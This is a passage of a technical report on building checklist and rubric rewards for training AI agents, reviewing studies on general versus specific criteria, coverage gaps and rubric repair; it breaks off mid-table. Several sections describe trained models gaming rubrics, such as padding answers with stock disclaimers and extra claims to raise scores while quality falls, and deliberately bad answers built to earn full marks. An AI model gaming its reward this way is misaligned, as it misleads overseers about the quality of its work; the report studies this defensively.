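The question-specific criteria scored 0.9 points higher than the general criteria on average, but this lead came entirely from instruction following. The general criteria probably did worse there because instructions about length, format or keywords change from one prompt to the next, and a fixed list cannot cover them all. Across the other six tests, the general criteria scored about half a point higher. On health conversations and writing, the question-specific criteria did worse than no criteria.

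Li and colleagues trained only one small model, so the smaller differences may not hold elsewhere. Their experiment also gave specific criteria an advantage they would not have in a company's checklist, because each training question had its own criteria. A fixed checklist has to apply the same specific criteria to decisions they were not written for. The general criteria still did nearly as well in the experiment, which is encouraging for anyone who cannot write new criteria for each decision.

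Specific criteria did much better in a narrower setting. Zhang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant and tested it on 200 conversations. With automatically verifiable rewards alone, it scored 55.1 for helpfulness. Adding general criteria raised this to 58.7, while adding criteria written for each request raised it to 67.6. Using both gave 67.8 and largely removed the duplicate recommendations and invented product identifiers that the specific criteria had caused. The assistant was tested on the same sort of request it had trained on, which is where specific criteria should have the advantage.

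A checklist writer cannot always be specific, because the task may not settle what a good answer contains. Zhang and colleagues found that open questions lead to vague rubrics, and that narrowing a question carelessly can produce criteria that no sampled answer meets. One user had asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model turned this into a question about the upper limit in a particular medical society's 2018 guideline and produced six criteria, including one that required a figure of 916 ng/dL. All four sampled answers failed every criterion, so they provided no training signal under GRPO.

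They fixed this by putting the necessary facts into the question. They first collected the key points from several stronger models' answers, then built a scenario around one or two of them. Here, the model had to advise on a powerlifter whose morning testosterone was 1,450 ng/dL. The new criteria required the answer to rule out natural causes and consider outside sources of the hormone. Ten of the 13 criteria distinguished between the sampled answers, so they provided a training signal.

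A criterion that requires a recall recommendation to follow section 4 of the company's safety policy is very specific, but an agent without access to the policy can only fail or guess. Attaching the policy to the task would fix this, as would replacing the criterion with one about something the agent does have, such as the cost of each option.

The model trained with the rewritten questions scored 76.5 on a test of difficult prompts, up from 71.0 before this training. A model trained with rubrics on the original questions scored 68.6. The first model also improved on legal, moral and narrative reasoning, although its training covered only instruction following. Its average on those three tests rose from 56.4 to 62.7, compared with 58.1 for the model trained on the original questions.

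Across the whole dataset, rewriting the criteria reduced the share that checked a specific fact from 66.6% to 37.7% and raised the share that checked a chain of reasoning from 5.9% to 24.6%. This may explain why the gains carried over, since reasoning applies to more cases than any one fact does. However, each result comes from a single run, and 30% of the reward came from general criteria, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the method produced the gains.

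### What broad principles achieved in 2023

An earlier experiment comes closer to testing whether a general criterion can cover something its authors did not list. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a language model compares pairs of answers using written principles. A second model, the preference model, learns from these comparisons to score new answers, and its scores can be used as a reward in training.

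To isolate the effect of the wording, Kundu and colleagues trained two preference models on the same questions and answers and changed only the principles. One set of principles targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. The other consisted of nine versions of the idea that the answer should be best for humanity.

On tests of the listed traits, the broad principles in some cases did nearly as well as principles that named the trait. They were weakest on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the preference model picked the harmless answer almost 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Naming the trait helped most here because self-identity is less obviously linked to the good of humanity.

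The result reversed on 500 comparisons of ordinary harmfulness, which the five traits did not cover. Preference models trained on the broad principles consistently did better on these than the best model trained on the specific ones. This is a small demonstration of the main argument for general criteria, although it concerns harmful conversation rather than decisions.

Broad principles also had two weaknesses. First, on the trait tests, they worked only when the preference model had 175 billion parameters, the largest size tried. The specific principles also worked best at that size, but with them a preference model of 52 billion parameters already handled some of the simpler traits reasonably well. The same model applied the principles throughout, so the difference lay in how well each preference model learned from the resulting comparisons. Second, when Kundu and colleagues used the broad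 principles as the only source of reward, the model being trained started to avoid questions after about 250 training steps, because nothing in the reward favoured being helpful. Adding comparisons of helpfulness prevented this.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model interprets a broad principle such as "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before release. *C3AI* (2025) describes a project that let members of the public propose and vote on guidelines, and notes that researchers had not yet studied how far a trained model follows any particular principle. Developers should therefore check whether each criterion, general or specific, produces the behaviour it is meant to produce.

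### A general checklist for forecasting

The best case so far for a fixed general checklist comes from an agent that predicts real events. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric called SEIPH, named after its five parts. None of its 15 criteria mentions a particular subject, so the same list serves for company earnings, the weather, football matches and film revenues.

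| Part | What its three criteria require of the agent |
|---|---|
| Search | Look for facts that could change the forecast; cover the main unknowns; stop when new results add little |
| Evidence | Use identifiable, authoritative sources; check that they are current and concern the right event; treat rumours and repeated reports with caution |
| Inference | Keep facts apart from assumptions; consider a competing scenario or counterevidence; explain how present facts could lead to the outcome |
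| Probability | Rank the outcomes as the evidence suggests; base the numbers on a reference such as past frequency; change them in proportion to new evidence |
| History | Keep notes that match what the agent found; preserve conflicts and uncertainty; pass on what the next stage of research needs |

These criteria are broad but fairly precise. For example, "Consider a competing scenario or counterevidence" gives a grader something definite to look for. The grader is a language model that has no access to the event's outcome, so it cannot reward a lucky guess.

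The agent works in stages. At the end of each one, it writes a summary of its evidence and current probabilities and discards the raw search results. The grader gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points, *x*, and the reward for the stage is:

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{5}\displaystyle\sum_{d=1}^{5}\dfrac{x_{d,1}+x_{d,2}+x_{d,3}}{6} & \text{if there is no critical violation} \\[2ex] -1 & \text{if there is one} \end{cases}$$

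Critical violations are invented or untraceable facts, notes that distort the evidence, drifting to a different event or date, using a leaked outcome, and invalid probabilities. A stage that earns 24 of the 30 points has a reward of 0.8. If it also contains an invented fact, the reward is −1, which is worse than earning no points. Under a weighted sum, good work elsewhere could have made up for the fabrication.

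Under GRPO, a penalty this large makes it harder to separate the other answers. If three answers earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their advantages are about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Adding a fourth answer with a reward of −1 changes the first three advantages to about 0.70, 0.57 and 0.45, so training makes all three answers more probable and barely distinguishes between them. This tradeoff is reasonable for stopping fabrication, but less so for a minor fault.

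Chai and colleagues started with Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters. They trained it first on examples of working in stages and then on 680 questions with SEIPH rewards. They named the resulting models DeepForecaster-PPO and DeepForecaster-GRPO after the two training algorithms. PPO, unlike GRPO, compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. The table gives Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

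| Agent | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket-Sim, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Original model, SEIPH training with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Original model, SEIPH training with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Model trained to work in stages | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| DeepForecaster-PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

DeepForecaster-PPO had the best Brier scores of all the agents tested, including much larger ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.184 and 0.205. Prediction-market prices, which reflect human traders' judgement, scored even better, at 0.134 on the Polymarket questions.

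The checklist was not enough by itself. When the agent did not work in stages and received a single reward for all its research, PPO training hardly changed one score and worsened the other, although GRPO training helped. Grading shorter stages probably makes it clearer which behaviour earned the reward, but the agents that worked in stages had also seen examples first, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grading in stages.

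Chai and colleagues did not train the same agent with a different rubric, so their results do not show that general criteria beat specific ones. They also analysed 150 research attempts by existing agents and found that attempts with reasoning errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as attempts without them. They take this to mean that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. That is plausible, but the finding could also mean that some of the errors they counted matter little for accuracy.

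Most importantly, all of SEIPH's questions belong to one decision type. They cover many subjects, but a forecaster does not have to invent courses of action, weigh one aim against another or arrange for anyone to act. If a developer used SEIPH to grade the recall, an agent could earn full marks for a well-supported 20% chance of a defect and still recommend the wrong option. The criterion on looking for facts that could change the forecast is similar to the question of whether to test first, but it concerns searching the web and would not settle whether a test result is worth half a million dollars.

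### Which considerations deserve a specific criterion

The break-even calculation counted only experts' time. For an important decision, the cost of choosing badly can matter far more. Let *F* be the cost of writing the specific criteria, *n* the number of decisions they will cover before they need revision, *s* the adjudication cost saved per decision, *p* the reduction in the chance of a wrong choice, and *L* the loss from a wrong choice. The criteria are worth writing if:

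$$n\,(s + pL) > F$$

At an assumed $200 an hour, the 40 hours of writing cost $8,000. In the recall example, the wrong recommendation cost $2.7 million more than the right one. Criteria that reduced the chance of that mistake by one percentage point would save $27,000 on average, so they would be worth writing for a single recall. For orders of office paper, where a mistake costs perhaps $50, reducing the chance of a mistake by ten percentage points would save only $5 per order on average. Nearly all the benefit would have to come from saving time on a large number of orders.

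Cost is only part of the rule. A consideration deserves its own specific criterion if it meets all of these conditions:

- **It can change the choice.** The chance of late delivery can decide between suppliers, but the format of the comparison table cannot.
- **It recurs or carries high stakes.** The formula above combines the two.
- **The grader can check it.** The answer and the material given to the agent must contain everything needed for a verdict.
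- **Its author can state when it applies.** "For supplier choices, gives each supplier's chance of late delivery" will not reward an agent for discussing deliveries in a recall, provided that the grader leaves out criteria that do not apply.

On the supplier checklist, late delivery and whether two suppliers depend on the same factory each warrant a specific criterion. Naming the person who will carry out the decision does not need one, because it matters in much the same way for every type of decision.

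A consideration that fails any of these conditions may still belong in a general criterion, as long as the criterion specifies something the grader can find. "Shows awareness of uncertainty" is too loose, since almost any cautious sentence would satisfy it. "Names a fact that would change the recommendation if it turned out differently" is much harder to satisfy with empty text, and it also works for decisions the checklist's author did not foresee.

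## Finding what a checklist leaves out before training

The rule for choosing specific criteria applies only to considerations someone has already thought of. Experiments on incomplete lists suggest that asking the checklist's author or another expert whether anything is missing is a poor way to find the others. Reviewers do better with something that brings the missing item to mind, such as a record of past decisions, an unfamiliar case or a deliberately bad answer.

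The evidence comes from psychology experiments, the construction of two financial benchmarks, and rubrics that models wrote for chat questions. None of it measures how many gaps a review finds in a checklist for agents' decisions.

### Why people overlook missing items

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing. Their tree of reasons a car might fail to start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

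Some students saw the full tree, while others saw one with three branches removed. Cars still fail for the reasons on the removed branches, so the second group should have moved those branches' share of failures to "all other problems". In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report that most of that share did not move there. They repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

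| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had | Part of the removed share that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

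The fourth column comes from the estimates of similar people who saw the full tree, so it shows what participants believed when the diagram reminded them, not how often cars fail for each reason. The groups were small, and the mechanics did somewhat better than the students but still moved less than half of the missing share. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust fully. Experts are therefore worth asking, but their impression that a list is complete is weak evidence that it is.

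In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely. A short checklist might similarly make a decision look safer than it is. The comparison is not exact, because the participants estimated frequencies and did not search for missing items. However, they had an "all other problems" branch to remind them that the list was incomplete, and most checklists have no such item.

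Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- Availability: people judge by what comes to mind, and a missing branch does not.
- Ambiguity: people assign a cause from a missing branch to one that is still there.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

The researchers varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and separately observed how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity sometimes adds to the problem.

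If missing items do not come to mind, reading the checklist more carefully will not help much, so reviewers should write down what matters to a decision before they see the checklist. Ambiguity is a risk when a criterion is as loose as "considers the main risks", because a reviewer can assume that it covers almost anything. Asking the reviewer to describe an answer that would fail the criterion exposes the problem.

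Slovic and colleagues also list things that experts have overlooked in technical risk assessments, which are useful prompts for a reviewer. They include human error, slow cumulative harm, how a system behaves as a whole and how people respond to safety measures. Another is a single cause that disables several supposedly independent systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables were too close together. Failing to notice that two suppliers rely on the same factory is the same kind of omission.

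### An inventory of past decisions

An author can find considerations in past decisions that they would not think of alone. The procedure below is an untested proposal, although the financial benchmarks use versions of some of its steps.

1. List the decision types that the authors had in mind, and how many real decisions of each type they examined.
2. For each past decision, record the consideration that settled it, meaning the one that would have changed the choice if it had been different.
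3. Match each of these considerations to a criterion. If none fits, the checklist has a coverage gap.
4. Apply the checklist to decisions that its authors did not use, including some of other types.
5. Ask experts to compare pairs of answers to those decisions without seeing the rubric, and explain every disagreement between their choice and the score.

Step 2 needs some care because the consideration that settled a decision may not be the one people discussed most. Suppose a company paid more for a part because the cheaper supplier could not deliver before the production line restarted. The delivery date settled this decision, even if most of the discussion was about price. The person keeping the record should work from documents written before anyone knew the outcome, since hindsight changes what people think mattered. Ideally this person has not read the checklist, which would draw their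 attention to some considerations and away from others.

For step 4, a company that has never recalled a product can use published accounts of other companies' recalls or invent realistic cases. Invented cases depend on their author's imagination, so they work best when someone with experience of recalls writes them.

In step 5, experts comparing the two recall answers would probably prefer Answer B, which recommends the test, to the higher-scoring Answer A. Their reasons would show that the supplier items are irrelevant and that the checklist lacks an item on testing. Without the supplier items, the two answers would tie, so a tie should also count as a disagreement between the checklist and the experts when the experts clearly prefer one answer.

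| What the reviewers find | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion covers the experts' reason | Coverage gap | Add a criterion and state when it applies |
| The worse answer earned points for something that does not matter here | Irrelevant criterion | Limit the criterion to the decisions it suits |
| The better answer lost points for doing the right thing | Reversed criterion | Add an exception |
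| The right criterion favoured the better answer, but other items outweighed it | Poor weighting | Change the weights or the method of aggregation |
| The grader misjudged whether an answer met a criterion | Grader error | Reword the criterion or change the grader |
| The experts disagree, or relied on facts the agent could not have known | None established | Collect more judgements or correct the comparison |

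Experts are more likely to find rare gaps if they compare more pairs. If a gap makes the checklist favor the wrong answer in 5% of pairs, 20 randomly chosen pairs have a 64% chance of including at least one such case, and 60 pairs have a 95% chance. At 20 minutes a pair, 60 pairs would take one expert 20 hours. Such comparisons are also useful during training, once the agent has had a chance to exploit the checklist.

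### Estimating what the inventory has not yet shown

An inventory can also indicate how many considerations it is still missing. Suppose it contains 200 supplier decisions, and 24 of them each turned on a consideration that settled no other decision. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of these one-off cases by the total:

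$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1}{n} = \frac{24}{200} = 0.12$$

About 12% of further decisions from the same source should therefore turn on a consideration that the inventory does not yet contain.

For 24 of the 200 decisions in the inventory, the deciding consideration appears in none of the other 199. Someone who had seen all the other decisions would therefore have found the deciding consideration new in 12% of cases, and the next decision is likely to have about the same chance of involving a new one.

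The same argument works in symbols. If consideration *k* settles a share *p* of all decisions, the chance that it is absent from *n* − 1 decisions and then settles the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Adding this up over all considerations gives the average value of the estimate:

$$E\left[\frac{n_1}{n}\right] = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

This is exactly the chance of meeting something new after *n* − 1 decisions. After *n* decisions the chance is slightly lower, so the estimate is a little too high on average, but the difference is negligible for an inventory of this size.

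Random variation matters more. The usual approximation for the standard error also uses *n*₂, the number of considerations that settled exactly two decisions each:

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_1\left(1-\frac{n_1}{n}\right)+2n_2}$$

If 15 considerations settled two decisions each, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points and the 95% range is roughly 5% to 19%.

The estimate also depends on how specific the record keeper's labels are. Someone who wrote "risk" for half of the decisions and "cost" for the rest would have no label that appears only once, so the estimate would be zero. The labels should be about as detailed as the checklist's criteria. "Two suppliers depend on the same factory" is a useful label because an author could turn it directly into a criterion.

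The most important condition is that future decisions come from the same source as past ones. An inventory of supplier decisions is not a reliable guide to recalls. Even if every recall depended on a consideration absent from the inventory, the estimate for suppliers would still be 12%.

Mixing decision types can hide the problem. Suppose 190 of the 200 decisions were about suppliers and ten were recalls, and the two types shared no deciding considerations. If 17 of the one-off cases came from suppliers and seven from recalls, the separate estimates would be about 9% and 70%. Ten recalls are too few for a precise figure, but 70% is a clear warning, and the combined estimate of 12% hides it. Developers should calculate the estimate separately for each decision type and treat a type with no past decisions as unknown.

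People make a similar mistake when they rely on their own experience. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains. These people seemed to worry only about losses no larger than those from floods they had recently experienced.

### How two financial benchmarks check coverage

*FinEvo-Bench* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 120 financial tasks based on real cases. The tasks belong to 20 "scenes", such as calculating an insurance payout or assessing an investment fund. A scene is similar to a decision type. Its six cases share a professional procedure and a rubric, but they need different evidence and lead to different conclusions. The payout cases include a routine calculation, an ineligible hospital stay, a data anomaly and repeated claims that reach the coverage limit.

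Two experts write each rubric. The first drafts the criteria, points and grading rules. The second applies the draft to all six tasks and checks whether the criteria suit each case, cover the required steps and agree with the files and reference answers. The two experts correct any omissions before the agents are tested. In one example, the finished rubric also states when criteria apply.

This is a good check, but six cases are not many. A consideration that matters in one case out of ten has only a 47% chance of appearing in six cases chosen at random. The experts chose varied cases, which should improve the odds. But the rubric comes from the scene's reference procedure, so a second expert who trusts that procedure could easily miss whatever it omits. The check also covers only one scene, so it does not show whether a rubric for insurance payouts would work for assessing a fund.

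Deng and colleagues also had a financial expert and a model grader score 120 reports. Agreement between the two graders was 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their scores differed by an average of 1.6 points out of 100. This shows that the model applied the rubrics much as the expert did, but it doesn't show that the rubrics were complete.

Agents that kept lessons from earlier tasks scored between 9 and 19 points higher than agents that started fresh each time. The feedback they learned from was based on the same rubrics as their final scores, so these gains also cannot reveal a consideration that the rubrics leave out.

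Hahn, Shibata and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFinance*, take a different approach in a benchmark of 21 private equity and investment banking tasks. A professional needs about 27 hours for each task, and the rubrics contain an average of 84 criteria. Each criterion has one of three labels:

- Output criteria check whether calculations, conclusions and documents are correct.
- Workflow criteria check whether the agent found the relevant evidence and used it.
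- Judgment criteria check whether the evidence supports the agent's assumptions and decisions.

The agents' mistakes show why the separation is useful. In one acquisition, changing the closing date would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Several agents noticed that the buyer could choose the date, but the leading models missed the saving in every attempt. A criterion that checked only whether an agent had noticed the buyer's right to choose would have given those agents credit. In a task about drug royalties, agents applied the payment rules correctly to a forecast that left out a sales channel, so they would have passed a check of the arithmetic alone.

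An author can use the labels to look for areas that a checklist barely covers. On the recall checklist, the only item that clearly concerns judgment is "give a reason for the recommendation". Answer A meets it by stating that a recall is certain to remove the danger. The author could have noticed this weakness by counting the items under each label, but the count would not have shown which consideration was missing.

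Hahn and colleagues also had experts check the tasks, reference solutions and rubrics. When someone disputed a grade, reviewers traced it back to the source files and the record of the agent's work to see whether the agent or the evaluation was wrong. Explaining disagreements in step 5 of the inventory works the same way. But an answer that meets every criterion and omits something important may never be disputed, so reviewers should also examine some of the highest-scoring answers.

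Having many criteria does not guarantee coverage either. Hahn and colleagues warn that one early mistake, such as a wrong earnings figure, can cause many later checks to fail. Dozens of criteria may therefore measure the consequences of a few choices and leave another choice unexamined.

### What rubric-quality measures can detect

Some researchers assess rubrics directly, without waiting to see what happens in training. One measure that Aich and colleagues use is the content validity ratio, which comes from personnel testing. A panel votes on whether each criterion is essential. If *N* is the size of the panel and *n*ₑ the number of votes for "essential", the ratio is:

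$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

An item that gets four votes out of five scores 0.6. These scores help identify items that don't belong, but the panel votes only on items already on the list. All six applicable items on the recall checklist could get perfect scores even though the list has no item on testing.

Another measure, called representativeness, starts from the task. A language model plays five experts, who propose objectives and agree how much weight each deserves. They then rate how closely each criterion relates to each objective. Representativeness is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how different two distributions are) between the agreed weights and the weights the objectives receive from the criteria.

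Simulated experts can reveal a missing consideration if they think of it, but a high score is weak evidence that a rubric is complete. Suppose a product recall has two equally important objectives, protecting customers and limiting costs. A rubric that gives all its weight to costs still scores 0.69 out of 1. Developers should therefore check how well the rubric covers each objective, as well as its overall score.

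Aich and colleagues tested which faults the measures detect by damaging their 60 expert-written rubrics. They created 720 damaged versions, each with one type of fault, such as missing, duplicated or irrelevant criteria. Across eight of the nine types, a simple statistical model correctly identified the fault from changes in 17 measures 75% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A language model that read the rubrics directly was right 56.7% of the time and classified only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

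These results offer limited help in finding coverage gaps. When criteria were missing, the number of items fell but the content validity ratio held steady. A developer can notice the fall only by comparing the damaged rubric with the complete one, which someone looking for an unknown gap doesn't have. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing rubrics outside their experiment would need norms from a larger population of rubrics.

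Some measures can also improve when a rubric gets worse. Merging several criteria into one made the average criterion look more relevant, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task. A developer who selected rubrics for average relevance would therefore tend to choose criteria that demand several things at once. Mahmoud and colleagues' graders gave undeserved credit most often on such criteria.

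### Attacking the checklist with bad answers

A developer can look for gaps in a checklist by asking someone to write a bad answer that earns full marks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with language models. Its method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric for one question and repeats two stages.

In the attack, one model writes an answer intended to meet every criterion despite having a serious defect. A grader checks that the answer earns full marks, and another model confirms that the defect is present and that it makes the answer substantially worse. In the repair, a model revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks. The grader confirms that it does, and another model checks that the revision addresses the defect and preserves the valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

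An attacker testing the recall checklist could extend Answer A to also discuss spare capacity and contract length. The answer would then score 10 out of 10 while still recommending the option that costs $2.7 million more. The repair would have to make this answer lose marks, for example by requiring a comparison of the options' expected costs. Removing the supplier items would not be enough, since the answer would still meet the remaining six.

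Yang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The figures below show how often the rubric scored the better answer higher, averaged over nine sets of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming, chat and safety questions. Ties counted as half.

| How the rubric was produced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it from the question, with no repair | 70.1% |
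| A model described possible defects and repaired them | 71.7% |
| A model wrote an answer that met the rubric, without deliberate defects, and used it for repair | 72.8% |
| RubricArmor: a model wrote a deliberately bad answer, another confirmed the defect, and the rubric was repaired | 77.1% |

The method in the second row is close to asking an author what is missing, and it helped very little. On a set of difficult chat questions it reduced accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%, perhaps because some repairs penalised good answers for unconfirmed defects. Writing a specific bad answer worked much better, though part of that advantage may come from confirming the defect, which the two weaker versions did not do.

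Repair improved the rubrics without making them much longer. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66. The repaired rubrics were also better for training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 user questions and compared five ways of producing rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On one test that corrects for answer length, the smallest model's win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% after training with repaired rubrics, and to 18.2% with unrepaired ones.

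RubricArmor depends on a model to detect bad answers. If the model misses a defect, the attack does not count and the gap in the rubric remains. If it flags something harmless as a defect, that mistake can enter the rubric. For important decisions, a human expert should therefore confirm the defects, with the outcome hidden as in the other comparisons.

The attacker also needs a decision to write about. Yang and colleagues repair a separate rubric for each question, so they always have the task that the rubric will grade, whereas a fixed checklist has to grade tasks that nobody has seen yet. An attacker writing about supplier decisions could discover that two suppliers depend on the same factory, but would have no reason to ask who might be hurt while a company tests a product. Developers should attack the checklist on as many types of decision as they can find, and keep some out of both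 the attacks and the repairs for a later test.

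## Recognising a coverage gap during training

Someone trying to fool a checklist finds only the bad answers they think to write. Training searches more persistently and reinforces any high-scoring answer, including one that exploits a gap in the checklist. The reward rises whether the agent's decisions are improving or only their scores are, so a developer can tell the difference only with a judgement that does not depend on the checklist.

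Most of the evidence on recognising a coverage gap during training comes from medical and scientific answers that language models wrote and other language models graded. One experiment trained agents to operate apps rather than to make decisions such as choosing a supplier.

### Judging the same answers with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues, whose experiments supplied the earlier figures on grader error, also tested for flaws in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 scientific ones. Each question had its own weighted rubric from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. For each subject, they ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the more reliable GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4,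 Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the results but never supplied the reward.

The panel rechecked the training grader's verdicts. It also compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, once using the rubric and once without it. The answers and the judges were the same both times, so a reversal in the panel's preference points to the rubric as the cause.

In the medical run with the stronger grader, judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. Neither comparison was tied on 432 of the 500 questions. On 304 of those 432, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

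The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows their average ratings and the results of repeating the test on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Medical questions, before training | Medical questions, after training | HealthBench, before training | HealthBench, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
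| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Training made the medical answers more complete but less correct, concise and relevant, and it lowered their overall quality. Each of the three judges, taken separately, found these losses.

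Overall quality still fell with the strong grader, but by less than with the weak one. In medicine, it fell by about 2.3 points with the weak grader and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 points with the weak grader and 0.3 with the strong one. The strong grader still made some errors, so the remaining loss cannot be attributed entirely to what the rubrics left out.

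### Rewarding what an answer contains

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the remaining loss to the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 of the medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which award points for something the answer contains, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which check that the answer does not contain something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule, accounted for 8.6%. The rest fitted neither group.

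Nearly half of the weight went to specific statements the answer had to make, and another 18% to lists, such as three symptoms of a disease. During training, the weighted share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria that required something to be present, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that required something to be absent. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria that required safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. A stock sentence can satisfy these criteria.

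The answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at eight points in training, so that differences in question difficulty would not distort the result. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many criteria they met (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to have come mostly from making more claims.

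A decision checklist can easily have the same imbalance. All six criteria in the supplier table at the start of this report reward something the answer includes. An agent that provides the required items loses nothing by adding two pages of irrelevant supplier history or a made-up probability. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. Adding up the weight of the absence-based criteria takes a few minutes and gives an early warning.

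The medical result probably has two causes from the earlier repair table, coverage gaps and poor weighting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the result to a third cause, adding criteria up, which the next section examines.

### How far the evidence reaches

The link between presence-based criteria and lower quality is a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with more absence-based criteria to see whether quality recovered. They note that the decline was smaller on HealthBench, where only 76.1% of the weight rewards presence. But that balance cannot explain why the ratings fell less, because the model had trained on the RubricHub rubrics in both cases and the judges saw no rubric. The questions themselves may have mattered more, since answers to HealthBench questions grew by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the other medical questions.

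The judges were language models, and they were checked against medical and scientific experts only on their verdicts on individual criteria, not on their preferences between whole answers. For the comparison without the rubric, their prompt listed the five qualities in the table, emphasised factual correctness, and instructed them to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. They were in effect applying a general rubric that included conciseness. A reader who cares more about completeness might think the answers had lost less quality, although the drop in factual correctness would be hard to excuse.

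Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated rubric training three times on a different model, Qwen3-4B. It then had two judges compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. In medicine both judges preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. In creative and practical writing both almost always preferred the trained model. The medical reversal therefore looks reliable, but a developer who relied on a single judge in science could have reached either conclusion. Using judges from several model families, and human experts for some of the pairs, makes this mistake less likely.

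The experiment's main limitation as evidence about fixed checklists is that RubricHub's rubrics were specific to each question. It shows how incomplete criteria affect training, but it did not test a checklist on a new type of decision. It is reasonable to expect more gaps in that case, since nobody wrote the criteria with that decision in mind, but these results give no estimate of how many there would be or how harmful they would be.

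### The nearest test with agents

A direct test would be to train an agent with a fixed checklist on some types of decision, then give it a type that neither the checklist's authors nor the training had covered. Judges who had not seen the checklist would compare its decisions with those of the untrained agent. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) come closest in *DRACO*. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to carry out instructions in simulated apps, such as following every artist with an indie song in the user's playlists. In one version, the grader applied a fixed list of 21 general criteria to all 90 training tasks. The list included fetching complete data, protecting passwords and other secrets, and stopping once the task was done. In another version, GPT-5.4 wrote new criteria for each task after seeing the agent's attempts. The table shows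 the percentage of test tasks the agent completed, judged by what it did in the apps and accounts.

| Training | New tasks | Tasks with unseen apps | Banking customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
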